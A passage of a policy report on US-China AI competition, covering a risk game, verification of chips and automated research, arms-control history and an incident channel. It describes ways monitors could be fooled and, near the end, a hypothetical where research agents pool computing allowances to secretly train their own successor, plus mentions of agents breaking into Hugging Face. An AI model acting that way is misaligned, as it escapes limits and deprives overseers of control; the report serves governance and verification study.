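| 20% | −12.0 | 4 | −18.4 | −23.2 | 23% |

Evidence that AI is dangerous and evidence that the rival is holding back can partly substitute for each other. Two governments that put the risk at 6% would each need to be almost sure that the other was holding back. If they came to believe it was 20%, a moderate suspicion that the other side was cheating would no longer be a good reason to race. Shlomit Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and countries that don't trust each other still cooperate in that field. In *The U.S. and China will never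 trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also argues that holding back makes sense for a country only when it can be fairly sure that its rival is doing the same. That confidence could come from being able to detect cheating, which is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification central to their draft agreement to prevent superintelligence.

### What the game leaves out

The most serious omission is the inequality between the two countries. If a halt would freeze China in second place, Beijing might value it at 1 instead of 4. The risk above which China would keep a mutual halt then rises from 5.5% to about 8.2%, so at a risk of 7% the United States would keep the halt and China would break it. Racing alone would also be worth less to China, since a country with one seventh of the compute can be less sure of winning.

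The game also assumes that both governments agree on *p*, but nobody can measure it, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is effectively putting it near zero. A government might also claim to believe the risk is higher than it really thinks, to frighten its rival into stopping. The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the payoff changes from −100 to −1,000 to represent the end of humanity, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and even a leader who thought the danger remote would have reason to hold back if the other side did.

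Companies rather than governments train frontier models, and they are also racing their domestic competitors, as Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American companies often say China leaves them no choice, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic might keep racing even without China, and a deal with Beijing would do less than the game suggests unless Washington also restrained both companies. A deal could still help by removing Trump's stated reason for not restraining them.

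Real governments would also choose more than once. Each side could hold back for a month, see what the other does and respond, which can sustain cooperation even when the risk is below the threshold. That works only if neither side can win outright within one round. At today's pace of progress, a country that discovered cheating after three months would probably still have time to catch up, but at ten times that pace it probably wouldn't. Governments also have many options between racing and holding back, including supervised research at full speed, so a limited red line would require less sacrifice than holding back does in the game.

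### Salib's proposal: pressure for a mutual deal

One way to make a halt easier to agree is to make racing less attractive to China. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose how to do this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, published by Lawfare in October 2026. They assume that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI industry, to encourage a deal that restrains both countries. Washington would give up the threat in return for a slower race.

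The proposal has an advantage over asking China to stop. At present Beijing can refuse a deal and keep closing the gap. If refusing meant falling further behind, Beijing might prefer a mutual limit, even if it disliked one. In the toy game, a penalty of 7 for racing would make China hold back whatever the United States did, because racing never gains China more than 6.

McGuire also wants to put pressure on China, but he would keep the export controls out of the talks. He would first close every loophole in them, which he thinks could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects China would then negotiate because it feared American models, and comply because it feared they would catch it cheating. Keeping the controls out of the talks conflicts with Salib's version, because a threat works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can end it by agreeing.

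Washington probably could not offer that. With the November rule, it already cut off much of what it might have threatened to cut off, and it asked for nothing in return. Lifting the restrictions as part of a deal would mean persuading Congress, where members have introduced many bills to tighten them, according to the NCAFP paper. A president could promise relief and then fail to deliver it, and Chinese negotiators know this.

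China can also apply pressure. When it announced controls on rare earths in October 2025, Washington agreed to a truce within weeks. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, the US administration needed Chinese minerals and magnets, wanted Beijing to end its boycott of American soybeans, and had put off its tariffs so often that the threat was losing credibility. A US threat to throttle China's AI industry could end in another truce over minerals, without slowing AI development in either country.

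American pressure may also lose its effect over time. Cai expects further American restrictions to raise Chinese companies' costs in the short term and push them towards their own substitutes in the medium term, though she doesn't think a leap in capability would follow automatically. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that tariffs and export controls have failed where coordination on AI might still succeed. China's small orders for the H200 suggest that the search for substitutes has begun. If so, the threat weakens each year, which is a reason to make the offer soon or not to rely on it.

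Thorbecke objects to the whole approach because existential risks should not be bargaining chips. Chinese officials already suspect that talk of AI safety is a way to hold their country back, and an American negotiator who threatened to hold China back unless it signed a safety agreement would confirm that suspicion. Officials who sign under such pressure may also see little wrong with cheating. Salib could fairly answer that suspicion is already about as deep as it can get, and that years of keeping safety separate from trade have produced only one agreed sentence, on nuclear weapons.

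The hardest problem is that if the threat works and China holds back, the United States may still do better by racing on. In the game, this is true whenever it puts the risk of disaster below 5.5%. Trump, who says that whoever wins AI wins, has given no sign of putting the risk higher. A Chinese leader who could see this would expect to give up the race, watch the Americans finish it and perhaps face the same threat again. To make the deal mutual, Washington would have to restrain its own companies at the same time, in a way that Beijing could see.

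## Could either side check that the other had stopped?

On 8 September 2026 Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, saying, according to the Center for American Progress, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Even if both governments had promised to pause, neither would have had an agreed way to check whether the other was keeping its promise. According to Fudan University's AI governance centre, one AI laboratory's report also treats a pause as something that laboratories in several countries would have to do together, subject to effective verification.

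*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared AI computing is what the country claims, and that the country has no undeclared computing large enough to matter. The second job mostly means looking for chips and the buildings that house them.

### Finding the chips

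Advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track when they are new, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. With these companies' records, an inspector could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this is technically feasible today. China would also have to open the factories that make Huawei's chips to inspectors. Sales records show who bought the chips, but not what the buyer did with them or whether smugglers resold them.

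Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. With more work, investigators could probably trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. But an inspector could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and has located facilities that house about 15% of the chips.

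Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how quickly this gets harder as sites get smaller. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Appearance from outside | Can a satellite identify it? |
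|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for such a small building | Usually, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Not reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help, because a data centre draws a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the records usually come from a utility in the country under suspicion.

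These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Even a site with 10,000 could cross the Sanders-Casar bill's training threshold in about a month. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but they don't publish their success rates.

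### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. An electricity meter gives only a partial answer, because some calculations use much more energy than others, and the same reading could come from a little energy-intensive work or a lot of lighter work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this problem on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the theoretical worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for the kind of work its owner had declared. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The theoretical limit falls to about 6% if inspectors can also re-run the declared work, under several further restrictions and assumptions. A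 meter is therefore much more useful as part of a wider inspection than on its own.

A sensor can also detect patterns in the current. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or doing inference (running a finished model), and then had to flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

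This is an impressive result, but the method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with them, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. The test also used only one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who adjusts to the detector. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

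A different approach is to record what goes in and out of the data centre and check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's outside connection that timestamps all traffic and stores a short code for it, which would change if the data were changed. The inspector doesn't have to read the traffic, but can later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches the stored codes. Someone can also re-run a sample of the work on a trusted machine and compare the results.

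*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that re-running AI work on current inference software gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the inspector knows the settings that matter. Re-running had looked unreliable because chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and a cheat could blame any mismatch on this. These methods check declared work at known sites and can't find hidden sites.

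Chips could also keep secure logs of their own activity. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but each government would have to trust the other's chips and suppliers, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both on-chip and external monitoring until the technology improves a good deal.

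Few people are working on verification. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the number at barely 50 worldwide and called that count optimistic. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. One is the company's own system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The other is a test site run by Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

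### A draft treaty built on counting

The most detailed proposal for a verified halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

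The limits are designed to work together. At about 400 trillion operations a second each, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training but could not realistically finish a prohibited run. Inspectors would be physically present at the larger sites, at least at first.

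But MIRI's team estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the safe size for an unmonitored cluster would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after another. At the faster pace that Chan and colleagues estimate, it would fall to between two and three chips in the first year. The draft treaty also prohibits research that would make AI more capable, because progress in software would otherwise soon make the limits on chips ineffective. This ban would cover self-improvement, but it is much harder to verify than those limits.

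The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which must approve inspections of suspicious sites. Since the council acts by consensus, each country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Intelligence agencies could still investigate, but their suspicions might not lead to an agreed finding.

### Why self-improvement is harder to see

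A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, which gives inspectors something to look for. But self-improvement can happen in software, inside a company, on the same chips that serve its customers. Companies could therefore automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, as Chan and colleagues point out, and existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

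An example shows how little might be visible. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips in one data centre and that:

- it moves 20% of them from serving customers to its own research;
- each server contains eight chips;
- each server can run 50 research agents at once.

The company then has

100,000 × 0.20 = 20,000 chips,

20,000 ÷ 8 = 2,500 servers,

2,500 × 50 = 125,000 research agents.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the number of agents per server is the least certain because it depends on the model's size and what the agents are doing. But even with five agents per server, the company would have 12,500 agents, several times the research staff of most AI companies.

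An outside observer might see no change. The company has not bought new chips or put up a building, and the 20,000 chips draw roughly 20 MW whether they are used to serve customers or to run research. Customers tend to use AI less at night, so someone with detailed power records might notice that the site's power use no longer fell overnight. But the company could produce the same pattern by selling cheap overnight processing.

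A sensor that distinguishes training from inference would not catch the agents either, because running an agent is inference. On the chip, an agent writing code for the company's next model looks much like one writing code for a bank. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see the instructions and the output. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including software that screens everything models read and write for signs of forbidden research. Companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, but proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every chip would be much harder, and customers such as the bank might object.

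The agents would also need to run experiments, which do involve training but can be small. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s provides. No known detection method could find every cluster of that size.

Inspectors would have a better chance later, when the company had to test its discoveries on a big cluster. They could review the code for each large training run and look for undeclared methods. The company could still accumulate ideas in secret, but those ideas would be harder to use at a monitored site.

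The inspectors would also need to know how much automation is too much. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measures such as how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research budget between people and computing. A company could report these without revealing its code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has said what value of such a measure would show excessive risk, so even an inspector with perfect records might not know whether to raise the alarm. CSET adds that specialists start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

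A rule requiring human approval would be easier to apply, because inspectors would have specific things to check. They could compare the approval for a training run with the computer log of who or what started it, then ask the person who approved it to explain the plan. They would need access to the company and its staff to do this.

### Asking the people who know

People are the most useful source of evidence available today. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments already spy on each other. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could focus on a fairly small group.

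Inspectors can learn things from interviews that they can't learn from meters, such as whether the person who signs the approvals has time to read them. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But a well-prepared employee may lie convincingly, and scientists have not established that polygraphs can screen people reliably.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that inspectors didn't know existed. Governments could encourage them with money and protection. One US financial regulator, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to an AI whistleblower's family. But an engineer in Hangzhou who reported a secret state project to foreigners would take a much greater risk than one in San Francisco, so the same programme would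 give the US less assurance than it gave China.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's consent by intercepting messages, following chip purchases and recruiting people inside a laboratory. IFP expects that any deal made before better technology is ready would have to rely heavily on these agencies. But an agency often can't show its evidence without exposing its source, and the accused government can call the evidence a fabrication. An agency can also easily miss a secret project that involves few people and an ordinary-looking building.

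Automation weakens all of these methods. If AI agents do most of the research, fewer employees know what is happening, so there are fewer people to interview, recruit or protect. Scher notes that a secret project now needs both experts and computing power, but may later need only computing power. But inspectors who know where the AI agents are can monitor them much more closely than they could lawfully monitor people.

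In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that inspectors could verify limits on automated research with existing technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies and could read, but not alter, internal messages, code, experiment records and data on chip use. They could start with the research jobs that use the most computing power and check whether AI agents had begun any training runs themselves. Companies already keep most of these records. Permanent inspectors have some precedent. The US nuclear regulator has stationed them at every American nuclear plant since 1978, though they work for their own government.

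This is probably the best available way to check for uncontrolled self-improvement, because the inspectors would see who was making the decisions. But they would have far too much to read. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August alone. The inspectors would have to rely on AI to pick out what mattered, and if they used the company's own AI, a dishonest company could influence what they saw. They would also see only the companies they were in, so someone would still have to look for hidden sites.

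### What promises are worth without inspection

Some governments have kept promises that nobody could verify, but biological weapons show how badly such a promise can fail. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

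The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not understand the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force.

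Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. Without inspections, Soviet officials could tell themselves that they were only keeping up. The same could easily happen with AI, because its hardware also has more than one use. A server can handle customers' requests or help build the next model, just as equipment for growing bacteria can make vaccines or weapons.

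In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed, without provision for inspections, that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported the following June that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline had begun about a year before the agreement, so the agreement was not the only cause. Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and Washington's threat of sanctions may also have contributed. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, which Beijing denied.

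The agreement may still have been worth making if it helped reduce theft for two or three years. But FireEye could measure the change only because hackers leave traces in their victims' networks, which made both the improvement and the relapse visible from the United States. If a Chinese or American company let its agents run an unapproved self-improvement loop, the loop might leave no trace in the other country.

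American and Soviet negotiators did best when they limited things the other side could count. Their first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, capped missile launchers, which satellites could see. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to let inspectors watch. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. American inspectors also monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence believed that Russia had begun the work by the mid-2000s, after the inspections ended. Russia denied the charge.

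Choussat and Khoja take this history to show that determined rivals can inspect each other, and they are right that hostility alone did not prevent it. But a missile is a large object that takes years to develop and has no commercial use between tests. Large training runs are reasonably similar because they need many chips in one place, but the work of 125,000 agents is not, and an inspector can't learn what the agents are doing by counting servers.

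### The secrets an inspector would see

Inspection also exposes secrets, and AI makes this problem worse. Under the American-Russian treaty of 2010, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the details of their design. An inspector checking an AI laboratory for forbidden research has to look at the research itself. A useful training method may be only a few lines long, and an inspector who understands it can reproduce it later without copying a file. Inspections would therefore add to American fears of theft, while Beijing would worry that Americans were using them to learn about its armed forces.

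Choussat and Khoja answer that AI companies have already failed to keep their secrets. Employees move between companies, research spreads over internal messaging systems, and foreign agencies can get the rest through hacking or bribery. They may well be right, but the country that is ahead still has more to lose from sharing methods, and inspections could help its rival catch up. MIRI's team accepts that its draft would risk leaking sensitive information and would give up the American lead. The team thinks avoiding superintelligence is worth these losses, but a government that doesn't share its fears is unlikely to agree.

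Several technical proposals would reveal less. Re-running work in a small computing centre that both countries guard could confirm a claim without sending the code abroad. Amodo describes a broader approach, in which the parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else private, including the models and customers' data. One claim might be that a particular group of chips is doing only inference, although a company could still run research agents on those chips.

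IFP describes another possibility, an AI inspector that reads the confidential material, answers a question such as whether the company has broken the agreement, and then erases its memory. In principle, it could check the content of research as well as the amount of computing. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and a company from one of the two countries would probably have built it. The company under inspection might also trick it, as people already trick chatbots into ignoring their rules. And if it reported a violation, the accused government would surely demand to see the evidence.

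None of these systems is ready for use between rival states. IFP concludes that a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives some reason for optimism, because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspections would work only if both governments admitted the inspectors. Washington currently won't let Chinese companies freely rent advanced chips abroad, so it is unlikely to let Chinese officials into the laboratories of American AI companies.

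## Which steps on self-improvement could realistically be put on the agenda?

Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories soon, so any agreement in the next year has to work without inspections. A week before Xi's visit to Washington, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was about as cautious, but added that readers shouldn't count the two presidents out.

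Self-improvement is a hard subject to start with, and Asia Society expects it to come up only in "the most optimistic scenario". For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people who work on AI safety or in unofficial talks. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for the chance of meaningful progress and for importance. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. When Kimmel combined both ratings for the whole group, the highest-scoring topics were weapons misuse, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. A sample of thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts is too small and selective to support fine distinctions, but the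 former officials were less hopeful than the other six on nearly every topic.

The table lists six steps that officials could propose, from the least demanding to the most.

| Step | What it could build on | Likely objectors | What it would achieve if kept | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | The 2026 dialogue | Officials who suspect the other side's wording | Later promises would mean the same in both capitals | Plausible within a year |
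| Exchange of tests for automated AI research | Bessent's plan to compare safety testing | American hawks, some companies | Each side could spot a dangerous model sooner | Plausible within a year for tests of control |
| Loss of control as a reason for an alert | The incident channel | Companies, intelligence agencies | A warning after an accident | Plausible within a year if voluntary |
| Parallel statements that humans must approve successor systems | The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons | Opponents of regulation, some developers | A public standard for judging companies | Vague version within a year, precise one needs a change in politics |
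| Regular reports on automation | Domestic reporting rules | Companies on both sides | Notice that supervision is thinning | Needs a change in politics |
| A verified limit or halt | No existing commitment | Both governments | An end to uncontrolled self-improvement at the sites it covers | Needs a change in politics and better technology |

### Agreeing on terms

Agreeing on shared definitions would require a few officials, some technical staff and a regular meeting. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, put definitions first among the jobs of the standing body they propose. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for American and Chinese officers to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and each side gets something it values.

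Both countries already have some vocabulary for AI incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that at a workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguished between continually sharing safety knowledge and formally notifying a government of a particular incident. China's cybersecurity standards body sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the body ranks their severity partly by the importance of the affected service and the business losses. An unapproved training run inside a laboratory might not interrupt any service or cause any financial loss, so it would rank low on those two measures.

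The two sides could also use the same words and mean different things. Xi's phrase "controllable" AI might mean AI that doesn't harm its users or, as Kimmel points out, domestic technology that foreigners can't interfere with. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab cited by the Center for American Progress, has found many Chinese definitions of "loss of control".

Beijing has shown some interest in this kind of work. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington in a post to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks, made a similar point in May in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The Center for American Progress suggests accepting the distinction and defining a genuine threat narrowly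 at first. An AI system that starts building its successor without permission would be a good candidate for inclusion. Chinese officials could cite a Chinese safety framework that, as Thorbecke reports, now includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". That wording is closer to recursive self-improvement than the "leap" in the 2025 version.

A shared glossary could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings. In the unofficial talks, it took written definitions to end a long misunderstanding about autonomous weapons, and a rule on self-improvement would depend on much less familiar terms. But a glossary would not restrain anyone, and the governments could spend years writing it.

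### Comparing tests

A test for automated AI research might give a model a small training program and a fixed amount of compute, then measure how much it improves the program without help. Other tests would check whether agents stay within their limits even when breaking them would be useful. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings discussion in October, suggested technical exchanges about loss of control, models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain models. He hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

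Bessent has said he expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose keeping this exchange separate from bargaining. Each government would describe its testing and adopt whatever it found useful in the other's, an approach Sheehan calls "parallel". Neither government's testing would depend on a promise from the other. This would protect the exchange from disputes over chips, but it would give neither side a right to complain if the other stopped testing.

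Finding the right people for the talks may be harder than finding the right subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the American government. It has voluntary agreements with five leading companies but no power over what they release. In April the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations temporarily. China's closest equivalent, CnAISDA, is a network of institutes, only some of which test models. Asia Society notes that American officials have not seriously engaged with that community.

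American hawks would object that a good test of whether AI can do AI research could also be used to train it to do so, and that a laboratory that received one could use it to speed up recursive self-improvement. That is a reason to start with tests of control, such as whether an agent can get out of a sandbox, before tests of research ability. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious assessment needs access to the model itself, which many in Washington would read as a request for American technology. Even two American companies have found it difficult to agree on testing each other's models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models.

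The Center for American Progress wants more than tests. It proposes that both governments call research on alignment and control a public good and commit to publishing it. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into their own models. It would also open the talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and let the Chinese side ask questions. The briefing would reveal very little, since much of the information is already public.

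### Loss of control as a reason to call

The incident channel formally exists, but the governments have published no list of the events that should trigger its use. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Elmgren and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes that the list include loss of control, malfunctions, thefts by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Messages would be voluntary and contain only technical facts, without accusations. The State Department and CAISI would run the American end, and the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would run the other. The two sides would also exchange routine messages, so that they had already used the channel before the first real alert. The existing telephone link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a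 call.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Agents that quietly begin to train their successor may not endanger anyone immediately, so they might not meet this definition. To cover self-improvement, the two governments would need a more specific trigger, such as any training run above an agreed size that AI systems have started or altered without authorisation.

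Some Chinese experts seem willing to discuss this. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April on which they raised loss of control with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), presented a method borrowed from intelligence work, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would warn of a crisis and then watch for them. The three returned convinced of a basis for structured dialogue, though private dinner conversations don't show what a Chinese delegation would sign. After the September summit, IST's Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argued that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first emergency.

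### An unapproved training run

Suppose an American company lets its research agents run experiments on up to 64 chips at a time. One Tuesday night a group of agents pools dozens of these allowances and begins training a modified copy of the model they run on, using 4,000 chips. An engineer notices after 31 hours. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the run has used about

4,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 31 × 3,600 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

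That is 18 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval, but less than 2% of the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work. Nobody is hurt, and as far as the company can tell, nothing has got out.

The company's security staff have to hear first, because they must stop the run, cut off the agents' access and save the records before anything alters them. If the agents can read internal messages, the staff should coordinate by telephone. Then someone senior has to decide whether to suspend every agent of the same kind, which could halt a large part of the company's research. An engineer on duty early in the morning can't make that decision, and a research director may want to be surer of the facts first.

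The government comes next, and it isn't obvious which part. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But the California law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for days over whether pooling allowances was deception. If it was, the company would normally have 15 days to report. Either report would go to a state government, which doesn't conduct foreign policy.

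The company could call CAISI, which it probably knows, but no agreement would require it to. Trump's June executive order asks companies to show the government certain models before release, mainly to check their hacking abilities, but compliance is voluntary. CAISI would have to persuade the State Department, the Treasury and the White House that the US should tell Beijing. If everyone took the news seriously, the US might send the alert on Saturday.

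The company in Hangzhou would probably tell the CAC, which approves AI services for public use. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees the CAC, so the news could reach top leaders quickly. The foreign ministry would probably have to send the alert to Washington, but it has little technical expertise and couldn't decide on its own to admit such a thing.

A memo from IAPS, written after the two governments agreed to set up the channel, recommends a standard text template for alerts. For this case, a completed one might read:

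> On Thursday a US developer stopped a training run that AI agents had started without authorisation. The run lasted 31 hours. The agents combined many small computing allowances to exceed their limit. The developer has suspended the agents and has found no sign of outside access. We request no action and will write again within 24 hours.

The message leaves out the company's name, the model, the number of chips and what the agents changed in their copy. Competitors would most want to know about the change, since it might be an improvement. The message also doesn't explain how the engineer noticed the run, because that would help anyone who wanted to hide one. It does describe how the agents got past the limit, which would let Chinese laboratories look for the same weakness in their own systems while revealing almost nothing about how to train a model.

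Beijing could easily misread the message. It might conclude that American AI agents can now build their own successors, and tell Chinese laboratories to hurry. It might suspect that the company had ordered the run and was now calling it an accident. The line about outside access could look like an excuse prepared in advance, especially if a Chinese network had failed that week. And an official who remembered the November chip rule might expect the next message to contain a request.

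Routine contact would reduce these risks, because officials would learn what a normal message looks like. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in October that the two sides start with incidents that are already public. They could rehearse with the Hugging Face case. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after each incident, where specialists could ask about anything the alert didn't cover.

Silence also has risks, because if the story leaked three weeks later, Beijing would have to interpret the concealment as well as the incident. Still, the alerts a government would find easiest to withhold are voluntary ones about embarrassing events that harmed nobody abroad. The first real message is more likely to concern an agent that has already turned up in the other country's computers.

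### The same sentence in two capitals

In the next step, each government would declare that people must approve the building of any AI system's successor. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the obvious model. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to state it.

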